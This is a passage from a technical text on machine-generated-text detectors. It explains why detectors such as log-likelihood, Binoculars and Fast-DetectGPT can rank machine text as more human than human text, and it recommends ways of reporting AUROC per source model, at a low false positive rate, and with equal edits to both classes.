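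$$H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) > H(h) + \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, p)$$

Any of three conditions can cause a reversal, with or without an edit: less restrictive sampling, which raises $H(r)$; a source model whose patterns of output differ from the scorer's, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ large; or a scorer trained on the human texts, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p)$ small. After a paraphrase, $r$ describes the rewritten text, so the scorer's match with the rewriter matters as well as its match with the source.

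Suppose the scorer gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some position. A machine source that always picks the first word has an average log-probability of −0.51. One that samples the words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 averages −1.08. If people choose them with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, they average −0.95. The detector would correctly rank the first source as more machine-like than the people, but would wrongly rank the second as more human.

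Shill and Nandi's results on unedited RAID text fit this example. All nine detectors did best on a source that used greedy decoding and worst on one that used sampling. Log-likelihood ranged from 0.978 on GPT-2 to 0.334 on MPT. If the documents were spread evenly over the 22 combinations of model and decoding method, each combination had only about 33 machine texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. Binoculars' 0.430 on MPT could therefore be due to chance, but log-likelihood's 0.334 probably isn't.

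The comparisons below each change mainly one thing.

| What changes | Detector and text | Lower AUROC | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Log-likelihood, GEN | 0.03 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 0.78 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Scoring model | Binoculars, Kazakh | 0.51 (Qwen3-4B) | 0.93 (Gemma-4-E2B) |
| Rewriter | Log-likelihood, DetectRL | 0.25 (back-translation) | 0.92 (DIPPER) |
| Kind of text | Log-likelihood, text-davinci-003 | 0.22 (arXiv) | 0.99 (peer reviews) |
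| Statistic | Qwen3-4B literary imitations | 0.09 (Fast-DetectGPT) | 0.63 (Lastde) |
| Statistic | GPT-4o blog imitations | 0.07 (Lastde) | 0.58 (Fast-DetectGPT) |

The last two rows and the text-davinci-003 figures come from Gao and colleagues. Lastde kept the right order on one set of imitations and Fast-DetectGPT on the other, so neither statistic is safer in general. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both adjust for how hard each position is to predict, which removes some causes of reversal but evidently not all.

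### Reporting results so that a reversal is visible

An average over source models can hide a reversal. Log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.43 on GEN as a whole, which looks like a detector that barely works, but its AUROC is 0.03 for one source model and 0.78 for another. Researchers should therefore report AUROC for each source model and, as Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend, for each kind of task.

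They should also publish each class's scores before and after the edit. Without Fast-DetectGPT's average scores in Shill and Nandi's repeated-paraphrase experiment, for example, a reader couldn't tell that the human scores had fallen too.

Equal lengths matter especially for edited text, because many edits change the length. Tang and colleagues' detector caught 65.6% of the original machine texts in DetectRL-X, a newer multilingual collection, at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 99.9% after a model expanded them and 53.6% after a model condensed them, with the human texts unchanged. Like DetectGPT's $z$, the detector's score tends to grow with length, so some of that difference may be due to length rather than wording.

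Evaluations should report the detection rate at a low false positive rate alongside the AUROC, because a detector can do worse than chance on one and better on the other. On GEN, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from random scores, but it caught 24% of the machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, nearly five times what random scores would catch. Setting a threshold accurately for a 1% false positive rate also requires many human texts. Ozaman estimates that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, if set on 391 passages, will flag between 0.4% and 2.6%.

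Researchers need to decide before the test whether high or low scores indicate machine text. If they choose the direction afterwards, a reversed detector looks like a working one. Ozaman set the direction of 44 statistics on training texts. One of them, an entropy score from Llama-3.2-3B, then had an AUROC of 0.373 on the test texts. Choosing its direction on the test texts would have raised this to 0.627 and hidden the reversal.

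Finally, human text should get the same edit as the machine text. HART contains machine drafts that a person, model or tool had made more human, and human drafts that a model had polished. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.62 when Tang and colleagues compared the edited machine drafts with untouched human text, but 0.45 when they compared them with the polished human drafts. The two edits push the scores in opposite directions, so editing both classes made the ranking worse.

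A detector can reverse even when human and machine text are edited in the same way. Ozaman converted both human and machine passages from Cyrillic into Kazakhstan's new Latin alphabet, and the AUROC of Binoculars with Gemma fell to 0.346. Converting the passages back to Cyrillic before scoring raised it to 0.917. The two-sided result should therefore appear alongside the one-sided result.
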